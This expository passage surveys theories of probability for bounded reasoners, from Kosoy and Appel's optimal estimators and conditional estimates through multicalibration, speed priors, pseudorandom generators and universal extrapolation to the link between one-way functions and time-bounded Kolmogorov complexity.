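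Take x uniform on 1 to 8 again, with estimators that see only the parity of x, and let the promise be that x is at most 6. Three of the four odd numbers satisfy the promise, so the estimate for the promise is 3/4. Two of the four, 3 and 5, satisfy it and are prime, so the estimate for both together is 1/2. Dividing 1/2 by 3/4 gives 2/3, which is correct because two of the three numbers 1, 3 and 5 are prime. For even numbers, the same calculation gives 1/4 divided by 3/4, or 1/3, which is correct because only 2 is prime among 2, 4 and 6.

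In general, let c(x) be 1 if x is in L and 0 otherwise, and let q be the share of inputs in L. Let P_L be an inexploitable estimator for c and P_f|L one for f under the promise. Kosoy and Appel prove that the product P_L·P_f|L is an inexploitable estimator for c·f. Their proof splits the error of the product into two parts:

P_L·P_f|L − c·f = (P_L − c)·P_f|L + c·(P_f|L − f).

A gambler who bets on (P_L − c)·P_f|L is betting against P_L with a stake she can compute. The other part of the error is zero outside L, so it matters for only a share q of the inputs. The product therefore has a tolerance of about ε even if the conditional estimator's tolerance is as large as ε/q.

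Conversely, dividing an estimator for c·f by one for c gives an inexploitable estimator for f under the promise, but its tolerance is about ε/q. If ε is 0.0001 and 1% of inputs satisfy the condition, the tolerance is about 0.01. With negligible errors, division works for any condition that holds on at least an inverse-polynomial share of the inputs. If the condition holds for only one input in 2^k, the theorem gives no useful guarantee, although ordinary conditional probability is still well defined.

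The quotient can also come out above 1, when the estimate for "A and B" is higher than the estimate for B. Kosoy and Appel cap it at the largest possible value, and show that this changes little. On every question where the estimates are in the wrong order, a gambler can bet that the one for "A and B" is too high and the one for B too low. Her profit is

(P_AB − P_B) + (B − AB),

where P_AB and P_B are the estimates and AB and B are the true values, 0 or 1. The second bracket is never negative, because "A and B" can't be true unless B is. So she always wins at least the amount by which P_AB exceeds P_B, and on average this excess can't be larger than the two tolerances combined.

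Bayes' theorem follows from the multiplication rule. Multiplying the estimate for B by the estimate for A given B produces an inexploitable estimator for "A and B", and so does multiplying the estimate for A by the estimate for B given A. Two inexploitable estimators for the same problem differ only slightly on average, so these two products do too.

### What independence means here

Classical probability has the product rule E[F1·F2] = E[F1]·E[F2] for independent F1 and F2. It isn't obvious what independence should mean for deterministic questions, because x determines both answers. In the hidden-bit example, the best estimate is 1/2 for each of the statements "the bit is 1" and "the bit is 0". The product rule would give 1/4 for their conjunction, but the two statements can't both be true, so the correct value is 0.

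If an efficient algorithm can compute f1, the rule is easy. The gambler can multiply her stake by f1, so f1·P2 is an inexploitable estimator for f1·f2. The harder case is the one where both answers are uncertain. Informally, f1 is independent of f2 if learning f2(x) gives a polynomial-time reasoner no usable information about f1(x). Kosoy and Appel don't try to define this in full generality. They give a set of conditions under which it holds:

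- The answer f1(x) depends only on a part u of the input, which an efficient algorithm can extract.
- Given u, an efficient algorithm can generate random inputs x' that contain the same u, with the probabilities that D gives them.
- Along with each x', the algorithm produces an estimate of f2(x') that is unbiased on average.

A reasoner who sees u can then generate as many inputs with the same u as she likes, along with estimates of f2. Learning f2(x) therefore gives her no information about f1(x) that she couldn't have generated herself.

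Suppose that P1 is an inexploitable estimator for f1 that looks only at u, and P2 is one for f2. The error of their product is

P1·P2 − f1·f2 = P1·(P2 − f2) + (P1 − f1)·f2.

The gambler can't profit from P1·(P2 − f2), because that would be a bet against P2 with a stake she can compute. To profit from (P1 − f1)·f2, she would need to multiply her stake by f2, which may be too hard to compute. The generator supplies a value to use in place of f2. Since P1 and f1 depend only on u, replacing x with a generated x' leaves the average almost unchanged. The expression then becomes an ordinary bet against P1, which can make at most a small profit. The tolerances and the generator's errors add up. A generator that uses advice is enough for the proof.

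The simplest case is two puzzles drawn independently. Their optimal estimates can be multiplied if an efficient algorithm can generate the first kind of puzzle, and the second kind together with its answers. Kosoy and Appel compare the second kind to an exam whose examiner knows the answers despite having no more computing power than the candidates. Hidden-bit puzzles can be generated with their answers, because whoever picks x and y can compute the bit before publishing g(x) and y. For two independent hidden-bit puzzles, the constant 1/4 is therefore an optimal estimate of the chance that both bits are 1.

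Kosoy and Appel see a resemblance to Yao's XOR lemma, a result about combining many moderately hard yes-or-no questions into one that is much harder. Suppose that ten independent questions each have an optimal estimate of 90% for "yes". If "yes" counts as +1 and "no" as −1, each has an expected value of 0.8. The product of all ten is +1 exactly when the number of "no" answers is even, and its estimate is 0.8^10, or about 0.107. The estimated probability of an even number is therefore about 55%, only slightly better than chance.

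Even independent puzzles need a generator, because a puzzle can be statistically independent of another and still help solve it. Suppose that, for each k, the second puzzle is always the same string, and that this string is a secret key that makes the first puzzle easy. The string is constant, so it is independent of the first puzzle, yet anyone who sees both puzzles can now outperform P1. If an efficient algorithm could generate the string, competing estimators would already have had access to it, and P1 would not have been optimal. When the permitted advice is long enough to hold whole puzzles and their answers, competing estimators have that access anyway, so the condition is satisfied almost automatically.

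### A law that fails

The need for a generator also affects what happens when we relabel the questions. In ordinary probability, relabeling questions without losing information or changing their answers leaves their probabilities unchanged. Kosoy and Appel show that optimal estimators don't obey this law in general.

Their counterexample uses the hidden bit again. It relabels each pair (x, y) as (g(x), y), which loses no information and keeps the answers the same. The constant 1/2 is optimal for someone who sees (g(x), y), but it is far from optimal for someone who sees (x, y), who can compute the bit directly and reduce the squared error from 1/4 to zero.

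To carry an optimal estimator back to the original questions, Kosoy and Appel require an efficient algorithm that takes a relabelled question and samples from the original questions that could have produced it, up to a small average error. In the counterexample, this algorithm would have to invert g. If such an algorithm exists, the result follows from the product rule with f2 equal to 1.

### How far the probabilities are unique

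Two inexploitable estimators P and Q for the same problem nearly agree, in that the mean squared difference between them is at most the sum of their tolerances. If both tolerances are 0.0001, the mean squared difference is at most 0.0002, so the estimators differ by 0.1 or more on at most 2% of the questions. The proof needs no advice, but it assumes that nearly all inputs have polynomial length, so that one algorithm can run both estimators.

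Two efficient estimators, P and Q, also approximately agree when their squared errors are only known to be nearly minimal. Their average, (P + Q)/2, is also efficient, and its squared error is the mean of their errors minus a quarter of the mean squared difference between them. If no efficient estimator has a squared error more than ε below that of P or Q, the mean squared difference is at most 4ε.

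But no theorem in this section determines the probability that an optimal estimator gives for a single question, such as whether 7614829 is prime. An optimal estimator for whether k-digit numbers are prime remains optimal if someone changes its answer for one number of each length, even to a wrong 0 or 1.

The answer also depends on the population of questions. If the licence plate came from a list of seven-digit products of two primes, the best estimate of the probability that the same number is prime would be 0 instead of 24%. Frequentists have a similar difficulty deciding which class of cases an event belongs to. The theory of optimal estimators takes the population as given and doesn't help choose it.

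### Probabilities given a false condition

A conditional estimator produces an answer even for inputs that violate its condition. In the parity example, the best estimator given that x is at most 6 outputs 2/3 for every odd number, including 7. Only errors on the numbers up to 6 count, but the estimator can't distinguish 7 from 1, 3 and 5, so it has to give all four the same answer.

Kosoy and Appel prove a general version of this. Let R be an inexploitable estimator of whether x satisfies the condition, with R(x) at least r for every x. Then any two inexploitable conditional estimators P and Q nearly agree on average over all inputs, including those that violate the condition. In the proof, the gambler stakes (P − Q)^2 against R. Since she can't make a noticeable profit, the average of R·(P − Q)^2 over all inputs is close to the average of (P − Q)^2 counted only where the condition holds.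 Uniqueness makes the second average small, so the first is small too. Because R is at least r, P and Q must then be close on average over all inputs.

For estimates between 0 and 1, the mean squared difference is at most about 3ε/r. With ε = 0.0001, this bound is 0.0006 if r is 1/2 and 0.03 if r is 0.01.

Kosoy and Appel interpret these estimates as answers to counterfactual "what if" questions. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so nothing useful follows from supposing a false mathematical statement is true. The forum post *logical counterfactuals using optimal predictor schemes*, which contains a forerunner of the theorem, describes the result as "stability on counterfactual conditions". MIRI explains that one can condition on a falsehood only while lacking the resources to discover that it is false.

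In some cases the estimates seem to be what we would want from a counterfactual. Suppose that f is 1 when the hidden bit differs from the last digit of y, and the condition is that the hidden bit is 1. When the condition holds, f is easy to compute, since it is 1 if y ends in 0 and 0 if y ends in 1. Kosoy and Appel point out that a conditional estimator must then give approximately these answers on all inputs, including those where the hidden bit is 0. If the bit is 0 and y ends in 0, for example, the true value of f is 0, but the estimate is approximately 1, which is the value f would have if the bit were 1.

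However, the theorem shows only that good estimators agree with one another outside the condition, where there is no true answer for them to match. The estimate of 2/3 for 7 is the frequency of primes among 1, 3 and 5, the numbers that satisfy the condition and that the estimator does not distinguish from 7. It is what someone should expect if, for all she can tell, the condition might be true. This is closer to an ordinary conditional probability under ignorance than to a counterfactual claim about what 7 would be like if it were smaller.

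Optimal estimators can also disagree when the condition is easy to recognize as false. If the condition is that x is odd, one optimal estimator can answer 0 for all even numbers and another can answer 1, because neither is ever scored on them. The theorem therefore doesn't determine whether 8 would be prime if it were odd. Many of the counterfactuals that people care about have conditions that everyone knows to be false. R(x) doesn't have to be at least r for every x, since the same proof shows that P and Q nearly agree on the inputs where it is. But those are still inputs for which the reasoner can't rule out the condition.

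MIRI mentions an application to decision theory, in which an agent choosing between actions has to estimate what would happen if it took each one, although it will take only one. If the agent can efficiently predict its own choice, its estimates for the other actions are not well defined. Even if it can't, a conditional estimate reflects every correlation between the action and the outcome, including those the action doesn't cause.

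## Can predictions be built that no efficient test can fault?

An optimal estimator is one that no polynomial-time rival can outperform, and some problems have no such estimator. Researchers in pseudorandomness, and later in the study of fair algorithms, set a weaker requirement. They fix a class of tests in advance and look for a predictor that passes all of them. Such a predictor always exists if it is allowed to be larger than the tests.

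Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009), in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, proved the basic result. Take any function g from a finite set to the numbers between 0 and 1, any probability distribution on that set, and any class of tests, where a test c is a function with values between −1 and 1. For every ε > 0 there is a predictor h such that

|E[c·(g − h)]| ≤ ε for every test c in the class,

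and h combines only about 1/ε² of the tests by simple arithmetic. The theorem assumes nothing about g, which could even be a table of random answers too large for any small circuit to store. In that case h is wrong about many inputs, but no test in the class can separate the inputs where h is too high from those where it is too low.

### Correcting one test at a time

One of their two proofs uses an algorithm that starts with h = 1/2 for every input. If some test c in the class, or its negative, has E[c·(g − h)] > ε, the algorithm replaces h with h + ε·c and moves any value outside the interval from 0 to 1 to the nearest endpoint. It repeats this step until no such test is left.

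Each step is the same correction that turned a gambler's winning strategy into a better estimator, with the multiple of the test fixed at ε. It lowers the squared error, E[(g − h)^2], by more than 2ε^2 − ε^2 = ε^2. Moving values back into the interval never increases the error, because g always stays inside it. The first guess is within 1/2 of g, so the squared error starts at 1/4 or less, and it can't go below zero. The algorithm therefore stops after at most 1/(4ε^2) corrections, which is 25 for ε = 0.1. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) also counts the error from rounding h at each step and gets a bound of 1/(3ε^2), or 33.

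Take the primes among the numbers 1 to 8 again, with ε = 0.1 and a single test that is 1 on odd numbers and −1 on even ones:

| Corrections so far | Prediction for odd numbers | Prediction for even numbers | E[c·(g − h)] | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

After two corrections the correlation is below 0.1 and the algorithm stops, close to the best predictions based on parity, 0.75 and 0.25.

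If each test is a circuit of size s, then h consists of at most 1/(4ε^2) such circuits and some arithmetic. This bound doesn't depend on g, on the number of inputs or on the number of tests, so the tests can include every circuit of size s.

### Tests that use the prediction

A predictor can pass all its tests and still be bad. Suppose the class contains only the parity test and the constant 1, and that h predicts 1 for the numbers 1, 3, 5 and 8, and 0 for 2, 4, 6 and 7. Its average prediction is 3/4 on the odd numbers and 1/4 on the even ones, which matches the true shares of primes, so h passes both tests exactly. But half of the numbers are prime whether h predicts 1 (3 and 5) or 0 (2 and 7). The mean squared error of h is 0.5, twice that of always answering 1/2.

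Researchers who study fair algorithms call the condition that h satisfies here multiaccuracy, meaning that the average prediction is right on every set in some class. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced a stronger condition, multicalibration. They were concerned about a lender whose algorithm gives everyone in a poor community the same low chance of repaying a loan. That prediction may be right on average, and even calibrated, but it hurts the members who would repay. Multicalibration requires that, among the members of each set in the class who receive the prediction v, a fraction close to v repay, with an exception for very small groups. If a simple enough computation can pick out the creditworthy members, they form one of the sets, and giving everyone the same low prediction violates the requirement. Casacuberta,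 Dwork and Vadhan (2023), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, point out that multiaccuracy is exactly the condition in the 2009 theorem.

Multiaccuracy together with ordinary calibration over the whole population is already enough for a nearly minimal squared error. For any f in the class,

E[(h − g)^2] ≤ E[(f − g)^2] + 2·|E[f·(h − g)]| + 2·|E[h·(h − g)]|.

Multiaccuracy makes the second term on the right small, and calibration makes the third small. If both correlations are at most 0.01, h's squared error is within 0.04 of the best in the class. The bad predictor above fails because of the third term, since no test in its class depended on h.

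Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, arrive at similar conditions from a question much like the one about the licence plate. A doctor says that a patient has a 70% chance of surviving for five years. The patient's records are unique, so there is no group of identical patients whose survival rate could be 70%, and for all anyone knows the outcome is already determined. Dwork and colleagues ask only that nobody can refute the model by observation. Replace each patient's true outcome with a coin flip that has the predicted bias, and a medical board that examines the files should not notice. They distinguish four levels of access:

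- At the lowest level, the board receives only the patients' files and outcomes.
- With sample access, it also receives the prediction for each of these patients.
- With oracle access, it can ask for predictions about other patients of its choice.
- With code access, it can read the program that makes the predictions.

The lowest level is equivalent to multiaccuracy, and the sample-access level is equivalent to multicalibration, for closely related classes of tests. For both levels, Dwork and colleagues give predictors of size about s/ε^2 when the board's tests have size s. The exact size needed for multicalibration depends on how approximate multicalibration is defined. The construction by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues has a factor of 1/α^4 in its size for a calibration error of α, and according to Dwork and Tankala, every known construction needs a power of 1/α higher than 2.

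Oracle access requires a much larger predictor. If each test can query q predictions, the predictor's size is s·q^(O(1/ε^2)), so at ε = 0.1 the exponent of q is some constant times 100. Dwork and colleagues also show, under plausible complexity assumptions, that no construction at the top two levels can keep the predictor's size polynomial in both the size of the tests and 1/ε.

### Uncertainty as a mixture of coin flips

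A multicalibrated predictor sorts inputs into groups with the same prediction. Within a group where 30% of the answers are "yes", no test in the class can distinguish the true answers from flips of a coin that comes up "yes" 30% of the time. Casacuberta and colleagues use this to strengthen Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma from 1995. Under that lemma, if every small circuit gets a yes-or-no function wrong on at least a fraction δ of the inputs, the function has a "hardcore" set of inputs on which small circuits do barely better than guessing. The predictor of Trevisan and colleagues yields a hardcore set containing a fraction δ of all inputs. Holenstein had already obtained 2δ in 2005, which is the best possible, because guessing on a fraction 2δ of the inputs gives wrong answers on only a fraction δ.

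Casacuberta and colleagues' version applies to every yes-or-no function, however easy or hard, and finds a hardcore set inside each large enough group. In the 30% group, this set makes up 60% of the inputs. Roughly, it contains all the "yes" inputs and an equal number of "no" inputs chosen at random. The other 40% are all "no". A computational probability of 30% can therefore be thought of as a mixture of questions that are coin flips for the class of tests and questions whose answer is "no". The tests cannot reliably tell the two kinds apart. When the function is hard, combining the groups' hardcore sets recovers Holenstein's 2δ.

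More recent work gets similar results from weaker conditions. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) obtains the 2δ from multiaccuracy and calibration over the whole population, which together are much easier to achieve than multicalibration. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) does the same for pseudoentropy, a measure of how random something looks to an efficient observer.

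### Which comes first, the predictor or the tests?

These conditions look very similar to inexploitability, which requires that no efficient gambler can correlate her stakes with the estimator's error. Kosoy and Appel's review of related work covers Yao's XOR lemma and a model of prediction markets with small circuits as traders, but not the 2009 theorem. No published theorem seems to connect the two theories, so this is a comparison of definitions.

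Both definitions bound the average of an error times a test. The decisive difference is whether the tests or the predictor is fixed first. In the 2009 theorem, the size s of the tests is fixed first, and then there is a predictor, larger than s, that passes them all. An optimal estimator is fixed before the tests and must pass tests with any polynomial running time, including those that run much longer than it does. Such a test can run the estimator on any input, so in effect it has access to the estimator's code.

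Choosing the tests first gives explicit rates. With ε = 0.01, 2,500 corrections are enough for inputs of any size, but optimality guarantees nothing at any particular size. The tolerance can also shrink as inputs grow. For n-bit inputs and ε = 1/n, the algorithm makes at most n^2/4 corrections, so h still has polynomial size if the tests do. This method can't guarantee a polynomial-size h with a tolerance as small as ε = 2^(−n), since it could need up to 4^n/4 corrections.

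Trevisan and colleagues also show that no fixed predictor size works for every g. For each s of at least n, they find a function g for which every predictor of size s fails badly on some test that is larger than s by only a polynomial factor in n. They use g itself as the test, choosing it at random from a family of functions that circuits of size s cannot distinguish from random functions but that slightly larger circuits can compute.

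This doesn't rule out an optimal estimator for a particular problem, because here g depends on s. Dwork and Tankala instead let the size of the predictor depend on g. They prove that for any yes-or-no function g on n-bit strings, there is a size s, polynomial in n, and a predictor of size at most s that passes every test of size up to s^100 with ε = 0.1.

The proof uses the correction algorithm again, but with a growing class of tests. Each round allows tests of size up to the 100th power of the predictor's current size. If the predictor fails one of them, the correction makes it much larger but still lowers its squared error by at least (3/4)·ε^2. This can happen at most 33 times, so in some round the predictor passes every test allowed, although which round depends on g. The drawback is an enormous exponent, since the only general limit given on s for this case is n^(10^300).

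A predictor h that passes tests larger than itself is also approximately calibrated once its outputs are rounded, because such a test can compute h(x) and check the calibration. Optimal estimators are calibrated for much the same reason.

But these predictors are not optimal estimators. An optimal estimator has to handle all exponents at once, with a tolerance that shrinks towards zero as n grows. Here the exponent 100 and the tolerance 0.1 have to stay fixed, because the bound on s would grow faster than any polynomial if the exponent increased with n or the tolerance shrank towards zero.

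Kosoy and Appel prove that every distributional estimation problem has an optimal estimator with logarithmic advice, but only for a special fall space. They use one parameter for the size of the question and another, k, for the time available. The advice contains the best short program that runs in time k. A rival with k^2 steps might do better, but the best program's squared error never rises as k increases, and for yes-or-no questions it lies between 0 and 1. At most 100 of the squarings in the sequence k, k^2, k^4 and so on can therefore lower it by 0.01 or more. For this reason, the special fall space requires errors to be small only on average, over a scale on which each squaring of k counts as one step. A rival with more time can still do noticeably better at exceptional values of k.

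Dwork and Tankala describe a 2024 result that uses the same kind of counting. Minimising squared error over all neural networks of a given size automatically gives multicalibration, except at a limited number of "unlucky" sizes.

### Finding a test that fails

The correction algorithm continues while a failing test exists, but it doesn't specify how to find one. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues turn it into a learning algorithm that works from a sample of people with known outcomes. The data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets in the class, but its running time grows in proportion to that number because it checks each set in turn. That is practical for a thousand demographic groups, but not for all circuits of size s, whose number is exponential in s.

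Some classes have enough structure for a faster search. In general, though, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that learning a multicalibrated predictor is as hard as weak agnostic learning. In that problem, the learner receives labeled examples and must find a rule that correlates noticeably with the labels, given that some rule in the class does.

Casacuberta and colleagues note that learning can be hard even when g is itself in the class. Cryptography provides examples if one-way functions exist, because some functions are then easy to compute with a secret key but look random to any efficient algorithm without it. If g is one of these functions, the constant prediction 1/2 fails a small test, which is the circuit for g with the key built in. But someone who has only examples of inputs and answers has no efficient way to find that circuit. Whether 1/2 counts as a good prediction depends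 on whether the competing algorithms can receive the key as advice.

Kosoy and Appel avoid an exponential search by considering only very short programs. Their method applies to samplable problems, for which an efficient algorithm can generate questions along with estimates of the answers that are approximately unbiased on average. The estimator generates about (log k)^2 such questions and tries every program of length up to a multiple of log k on them, running each for k steps. It then answers the real question with the program that had the least squared error. There are only polynomially many programs that short, so the search takes polynomial time. If the generator is uniform, so is the estimator, and it is optimal in the same averaged sense as before. As k grows, the search eventually includes any fixed program, but not programs that contain a k-bit random key, which are always too long.

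## Can a polynomial-time learner match ideal Bayesian prediction?

A Bayesian mixture with unlimited time can learn to predict a source that contains a long random key, because the Solomonoff prior includes programs of every length. If an s-bit program produces the data, even one that flips coins, the mixture assigns every string at least about 2^(−s) times the probability that the source assigns it. Its expected total log loss is therefore at most s + c bits more than that of a forecaster who knows the source, where c depends only on the choice of universal computer.

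With a 1,000-bit source and a million observations, the average excess is about 0.001 bits per observation. By Pinsker's inequality, a forecast with that excess gives every event a probability within 0.02 of the correct one.

Because the mixture is uncomputable, Solomonoff suggested in 1964 counting only programs that print the data within a time limit. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on the form of the time limit and on whether one-way functions exist.

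### Charging for time

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior (2002) gives slow programs less weight instead of setting a fixed time limit. It comes from a search in which phase i runs every program of L ≤ i bits for 2^(i−L) steps, so in phase 20 a 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and a 19-bit program gets 2. Up to a constant factor, an L-bit program that prints x in t steps adds 2^(−2L)/t to the prior probability of x. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016), Filan, Hutter and Leike proved the first general loss bounds for this prior and for their own variant, in which such a program adds 2^(−L)/t.

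On a deterministic sequence, the variant's total log loss is at most L + log2(t), where L is the length in bits of a program that prints the sequence and t is the number of steps it takes. If a 1,000-bit program needs n^3 steps to print n bits, the variant loses at most 1,060 bits over the first million bits, and only 60 of those come from the log2(t) term. Schmidhuber's prior counts the program's length twice, so its bound is about 2,060 bits.

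For random data, Filan and colleagues assume that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute the source's probability for any string, up to a constant factor. The variant's expected excess log loss after n observations is then O(log n), while Solomonoff's is constant. The same proof gives a bound for Schmidhuber's prior that also includes the entropy of the data. The entropy of n fair coin flips is n bits, so the bound is useless there, and Filan and colleagues suspect that the O(log n) bound does not hold for this prior.

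Both priors are computable, but the known algorithms are extremely slow. Approximating Schmidhuber's prior for a string of n bits takes exponential time, roughly 2^(2n) steps. The variant takes doubly exponential time because long programs that run quickly keep a noticeable share of its weight. After k phases, the programs not yet found can still contribute up to 2/(k + 1), so the search may need about 2^n phases, and phase i takes about i·2^i steps.

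Schmidhuber's prior is faster to approximate on easy data. If some program prints the sequence in polynomial time, then approximating the prior along that sequence also takes polynomial time. But the number of steps includes a factor of 2^(2L), where L is the program's length in bits. For a 1,000-bit program, that factor is about 10^602.

No algorithm can compute either prior in polynomial time on all strings, and the proof needs no unproven assumption. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm approximated the variant to within 1%. Consider the sequence whose next bit is always the one to which this algorithm assigns the lower probability. Running the algorithm once per bit generates the sequence, so the sequence is computable in polynomial time, and by the loss bound a predictor that uses the approximation makes only O(log n) errors on it. But the sequence is defined so that the predictor is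 wrong on every bit, so no such algorithm exists. Filan and colleagues point out a similar limitation of the Solomonoff prior, which is not computable because it predicts every computable sequence.

One way around the contradiction is to fix the class of sources first. Vladimir Vovk proved in 1989 that a single polynomial-time predictor can learn every source whose probabilities are computable within a fixed polynomial time bound from a logarithmic number of program bits. The predictor may fail on sources that need a larger polynomial bound.

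### A 128-bit seed

The adversarial sequence takes longer to compute than the forecasts it defeats, so a predictor that runs in n^10 steps might still match the ideal on every source that runs in n^2 steps. This is impossible if pseudorandom generators exist. These generators stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. The hidden-bit construction adds only one bit, but repeating steps of this kind gives any polynomial length. Pseudorandom generators exist exactly when one-way functions do.

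Suppose a known generator expands a 128-bit seed into 10,000 bits of output. A Bayesian with unlimited time starts with 2^128 equally likely seeds, and each observed bit rules out about half of those that remain. After roughly 128 bits, only one seed is usually left, and the Bayesian can predict the remaining 9,872 or so bits with certainty. The total loss is at most 128 bits. A Solomonoff mixture, which isn't given the generator, loses at most 128 + c bits, where c now also covers the length of the generator's program.

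An efficient predictor loses about 10,000 bits on the generator's output. The probabilities it assigns to all 10,000-bit strings add up to at most 1, so no more than 2^9,980 strings can have a probability of 2^(−9,980) or higher. On true coin flips, its total loss is therefore 9,980 bits or less with a probability of at most 2^(−20), about one in a million. If its loss were this low noticeably more often on the generator's output, checking the loss would be an efficient way to distinguish that output from coin flips.

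| Predictor | Total log loss on 10,000 bits | Computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knows the generator and the seed | 0 | one run of the generator |
| Mixture over all seeds of the known generator | at most 128 | up to 2^128 runs |
| Solomonoff mixture | at most 128 + c | uncomputable |
| Filan and colleagues' variant, if the generator takes a million steps | at most 148 + c | doubly exponential, by the known method |
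| Any efficient predictor | above 9,980, almost always | polynomial |

Strictly, the definition of a pseudorandom generator applies to seeds of growing length k. With k-bit seeds and k^2 bits of output, the gap between efficient and ideal prediction is about k^2 − k bits. With 128-bit seeds, the argument requires that searching all the seeds be infeasible in practice. A machine that tried 10^18 seeds per second would need about ten trillion years to try all 3.4 × 10^38 of them.

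*Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) notes that if one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can succeed on all efficiently generated sources, even if it gets polynomially many observations and only has to reach constant accuracy. The paper proves a similar result for learning quantum states, assuming the existence of one-way puzzles, a quantum relative of one-way functions.

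By the usual measures, the 10,000 bits contain very little information. Their Shannon entropy is at most 128 bits, and the shortest program that prints them is at most 128 + c bits long. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that these measures miss what an observer with limited time can learn. Among models that run within a time limit, they choose the one that minimises its own length plus its log loss on the data. The model's length is the data's epiplexity, and its log loss is the data's time-bounded entropy. For the generator's output, the best efficient model is essentially "fair coin flips", so the epiplexity is close to zero and the time-bounded entropy is nearly 10,000 bits.

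Epiplexity can also exceed the length of the program that made the data. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, follows a few short rules. An observer with enough time can simulate it exactly, but one with too little time has to learn which shapes emerge and how they move and collide. Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the loss curves of neural networks during training. Epiplexity measures how much structure a bounded observer finds, but unlike the description length in Solomonoff's theorem, it does not bound regret.

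### If one-way functions do not exist

In 1990 Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin suggested that a time-limited form of Solomonoff's prediction would be efficient if one-way functions did not exist. Let Q^t be the distribution of a universal computer's output when it runs for t steps on t random bits. Their method, which they called universal extrapolation, samples a continuation of the data x from Q^t conditioned on x. This is Bayesian prediction with Q^t as the prior.

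One-way functions matter here because drawing from a Bayesian posterior amounts to inverting a function, the easily computed map from the random bits to the computer's output. If an algorithm can choose at random among all the bit strings whose output begins with x, it has drawn a program from the posterior, and the rest of that program's output is the prediction. Ordinary inversion isn't quite enough, because it may always find the same atypical program. But Impagliazzo and Michael Luby had shown in 1989 that if there are no one-way functions, efficient algorithms can also sample almost uniformly from the inputs that produce a given output.

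*Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) turns this into a formal definition. For every efficient sampler and every polynomial p, there must be an efficient algorithm that takes an n-bit instance and the sampler's output on it, and returns coin flips that could have produced that output. The joint distribution of flips and output must be within 1/p(n) of the real one. In this version, the algorithm may use advice and has to succeed only for infinitely many n. Extrapolation in this sense is possible if and only if one-way functions don't exist.

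Impagliazzo and Levin published no proof. Hirahara and Nanashima supplied one in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023) and worked out what it implies for learning. They assume that no function is one-way at infinitely many input lengths. A single randomised algorithm can then extrapolate from data x with any chosen error ε, in time polynomial in t, 1/ε, the number of bits to predict and 2^d, where d is the computational depth of x. Depth is −log2 Q^t(x), which is roughly the number of bits needed to describe x to a computer limited to t steps, minus the length of the shortest program for x without a time limit.

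A string is deep if it has a short description but every such description takes a long time to run. Random strings have little depth because extra time doesn't help to describe them. Pseudorandom strings also have little depth, because a seed and a fast generator describe them briefly. Efficient processes rarely produce deep strings. The probability that the output has depth above d is at most about 2^(−d)·t. The extrapolator therefore runs in polynomial time on typical output from any efficient process.

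The argument for the Solomonoff bound carries over to Q^t, because Q^t also gives every string at least 2^(−O(s)) times the probability that an efficient s-bit source gives it. The total excess log loss of exact prediction with Q^t is therefore still O(s), regardless of the amount of data. After about s/(ε²δ) observations, the extrapolator's predictions are within ε of the true conditional probabilities in all but a fraction δ of the rounds. For a 1,000-bit source with ε = δ = 0.1, this is a constant times a million observations.

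Pessiland is Impagliazzo's name for a hypothetical world in which problems in NP are hard on average but one-way functions do not exist. He considered it the worst of the possible worlds because it would have neither fast algorithms for NP nor cryptography. Hirahara and Nanashima describe it as a wonderland for machine learning.

However, most cryptographers believe the assumption is false. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) adds that the method needs the assumption even for restricted classes of sources that might be learnable without it. The assumption is unavoidable for sources in general, because an efficient universal extrapolator would break every one-way function.

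### The length of the shortest fast program

Let K^t(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, showed that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average. Mildly hard means that there is a polynomial p such that every efficient randomised algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of the n-bit strings, for all large n. The equivalence holds for every polynomial time limit t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n with a constant ε > 0.

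This is mild because K^t is easy to approximate for random strings. Few strings have short programs, so answering n, the string's length, is nearly always close. For 1,024-bit strings, this answer is more than 20 bits too high for only about one string in a million. The hard part is computing the exact value on slightly more strings than an efficient algorithm can manage.

To get a one-way function from the hardness of K^t, Liu and Pass define a function that takes a number L and a string of bits, runs the first L bits as a program for t steps, and returns L together with the program's output. Anyone who could invert this function could compute K^t(z) for most strings z by trying L = 1, 2, 3, ... until the inverter finds a program that prints z.

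The other direction starts from a pseudorandom generator. Its outputs have a small K^t, because the seed and the generator's code describe them, while almost all random strings have a large one. An algorithm that always computed K^t correctly could therefore tell the generator's outputs from random strings. But an algorithm that is right only on most strings could be wrong on every output of the generator, since in the example with a 128-bit seed these make up at most 2^128 of the 2^10,000 strings. Liu and Pass avoid this problem with a generator that adds only O(log n) bits to its seed and loses hardly any of the seed's entropy. Its outputs are spread over so many strings that an algorithm with few errors on random strings can't fail on most of them.

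Computing K^t on average and predicting typical efficient sources are therefore possible under the same condition, if we ignore the difference between all large sizes and infinitely many sizes.

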